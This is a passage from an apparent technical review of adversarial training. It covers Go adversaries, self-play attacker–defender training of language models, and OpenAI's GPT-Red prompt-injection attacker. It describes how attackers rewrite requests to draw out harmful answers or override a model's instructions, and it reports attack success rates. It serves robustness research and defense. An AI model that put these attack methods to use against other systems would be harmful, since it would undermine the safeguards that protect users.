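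The final defender was still vulnerable to new attacks. The table lists search effort in visits, the number of search steps the defender takes per move.

| Adversary | Defender's search | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth adversary from the run | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| New adversary, trained on the final defender | 512 visits | 81% |
| New adversary, trained on the final defender | 4,096 visits | 4% |

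The new adversary started from an early version of the original one and never trained against the intermediate defenders. It needed less than 5% as much computation as the defender, and its strategy was another variation on the circular group.

In some rounds, the run's results made the defenders look more robust than they were. The adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against the defenders they had trained on, but the ninth adversary beat all of those defenders, even when they searched deeply. The earlier adversaries had probably become stuck in poor strategies.

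Training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defender during the nine rounds, so refreshing the attacks more often would have required a lot of computation. It is unclear how much renewing the adversaries helped, because the two defences differed in the quantity of adversarial data as well as its age. KataGo's hand-written positions made up well under 1% of its training games, compared with 18% for the games against renewed adversaries.

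### Attackers that train alongside language models

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained one language model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request to get a harmful answer or an unnecessary refusal, and the defender responds to the rewritten request. A separate model judges the exchange, and the two roles receive largely opposite rewards.

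They compared this self-play with training only the defender on static attacks. The table shows how often attacks in four standard test sets succeeded against a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. In the last two rows, training also included ordinary conversations to preserve the model's general abilities.

| Further training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
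| None | 16.9% | 74.2% | 21.7% | 13.1% |
| Static attacks | 9.4% | 51.4% | 12.2% | 8.3% |
| Self-play | 5.4% | 27.2% | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| Static attacks and conversations | 12.2% | 50.5% | 10.4% | 8.4% |
| Self-play and conversations | 8.0% | 37.2% | 10.6% | 6.4% |

The defender trained on static attacks soon produced almost no harmful answers to them, but it did worse than the self-play model on most of these tests. Self-play used about 50% more training samples and took 44–48% longer, so fresher attacks may explain only part of its advantage. The self-play model also learned to write attacks, which could have helped it recognise them.

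Changing the defender also made the attacks more varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks in self-play.

Liu and colleagues prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives a safe response to every prompt. A refusal always earns the defender a reward of zero, while an unsafe response earns a negative reward. If some prompt led to an unsafe response, either the attacker could gain by using that prompt more or the defender could gain by refusing it, so the game wouldn't be at equilibrium. The guarantee depends on which responses the judge labels safe, and it doesn't apply to a run that stops before equilibrium.

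The self-play models were also tested against three attacks that adapt to the model. One of these, which repeatedly rewrites a prompt, succeeded 10.8% of the time against the 14-billion-parameter model, down from 21.8% before self-play. The comparison did not include the model trained on static attacks, so it does not show whether self-play defends against adaptive attacks better than static training does.

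OpenAI has used jointly trained attackers on a much larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, deal mainly with prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source tries to override a model's instructions. In a smaller controlled experiment, they trained defenders against three kinds of attacker:

- a language model with fixed parameters and no access to the defender
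- a language model with fixed parameters that could test attacks on the defender and revise them
- an attacker that trained alongside the defender.

The jointly trained attacker gave the fastest improvement and the most robust final defender. The second attacker was fixed but still produced live attacks, as PGD does, so the joint attacker's advantage over it suggests that the attacker's learning helps in addition to its access to the current defender. Joint training also uses extra computation on the attacker, which might account for some of the gain.

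An attacker trained alongside a single defender often settled on a narrow set of strategies, so Wallace and colleagues used many defenders with different weaknesses. As in the Go study, they also tested saved attackers against saved defenders, and found that later attackers almost always did better against every version of the defender.

OpenAI then used attacks from the resulting system, GPT-Red, to train GPT-5.6. For one test, the researchers ranked stored attacks by average success over several attempts, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. They also held out some datasets and all agentic coding tasks, in which a model works with files and software tools. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks in each test, and 89% in the best case.

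GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time in a separate set of scenarios where it could test and revise its attacks on GPT-5.6. This is stronger evidence of robustness than a replay of stored attacks. But GPT-Red had trained against models only up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. An attacker trained further against GPT-5.6 would be a harder test, as the Go adversary's rise from 0% to 92% shows. Wallace and colleagues say robustness is far from solved.

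### Separating staleness from quantity and diversity

A controlled experiment could vary only the age of the source model. For example, each run could have 20 rounds and add 200 new attacks per round. All runs would use the same requests, the same search effort per attack and the same number of training steps. One run would compute attacks on the current model in every round, another would update the source model every five rounds, and a third would always use the original model.

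An attack's age is the number of rounds since its source model was current. If the runs keep all their attacks, the average ages are as follows.

| Source model updated | Age of new attacks, averaged over the run | Age of the whole pool in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | 0 rounds | 9.5 rounds |
| Every five rounds | 2 rounds | 11.5 rounds |
| Never | 9.5 rounds | 19 rounds |

By the last round, the average age of the attacks in the pool differs by only two rounds between the first two runs, so an experiment could easily miss the effect of the refresh interval. Repeating all three runs with only the latest 200 attacks in the pool would make the difference clearer, because the average ages in the last round would then be 0, 4 and 19 rounds.

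Diversity is harder to match because changes in the model may themselves make fresh attacks more varied. One solution is a paired run, as in Section 7, in which a new model trains on the attacks saved from the run that updates every round. This keeps the number and variety of attacks the same. Training another new model on the saved attacks in shuffled order would test whether their order matters.

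When attackers have to be trained, the same number of attacks can require very different amounts of computation. In Go, a fair alternative to nine successive adversaries would use the same computation to train several different adversaries, all against the original program. The defender would then train on this fixed group for as long as it would have trained on the successive adversaries.

The final test should use attackers newly trained on each final model, with equal budgets and several starting points. An attacker taken only from the run with frequent updates could have an advantage against that run's model. A single new attacker can miss a weakness. The new Go adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, even though the run's own final adversary won 42% against much deeper search. Researchers should report the strongest result against each model and show how success changes as the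 attacker uses more computation.

### What success on stored attacks can show

A final model that fails on a stored attack has a real weakness, however old the attack is. Researchers can also use stored attacks to check, with little computation, whether later training has undone an earlier defence, and to test many models on the same inputs.

Resisting stored attacks is much weaker evidence of robustness, partly because researchers often keep attacks that have already worked. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) generated replacement attacks for its stored set until more than 90% of the harmful training requests had one that worked on the undefended model. This ensures there is something to defend against, but it can exaggerate the later improvement.

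Suppose every attack in a large set works half the time because the model's answers vary at random. If a researcher tries each attack once and keeps the successful ones, about half of these will fail on a second attempt even if the model hasn't changed. Retesting the stored attacks on the original model would show how much of the apparent improvement comes from this selection.

Defences usually do worse against attacks that adapt to the defended model. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares static and adaptive attacks on several types of defence, and the adaptive attacks succeeded more often against every type. Some of its adaptive methods train a separate attacker for each combination tested, much like the final test proposed above.

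*Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE* (2026) trains a detector of harmful prompts in rounds. It measures the detector's accuracy on new prompts before retraining and its improvement after retraining on all the prompts so far. Neither measure shows how the retrained detector performs on attacks made after its latest update. The next round provides that result for every version except the last, which is the one people will use.
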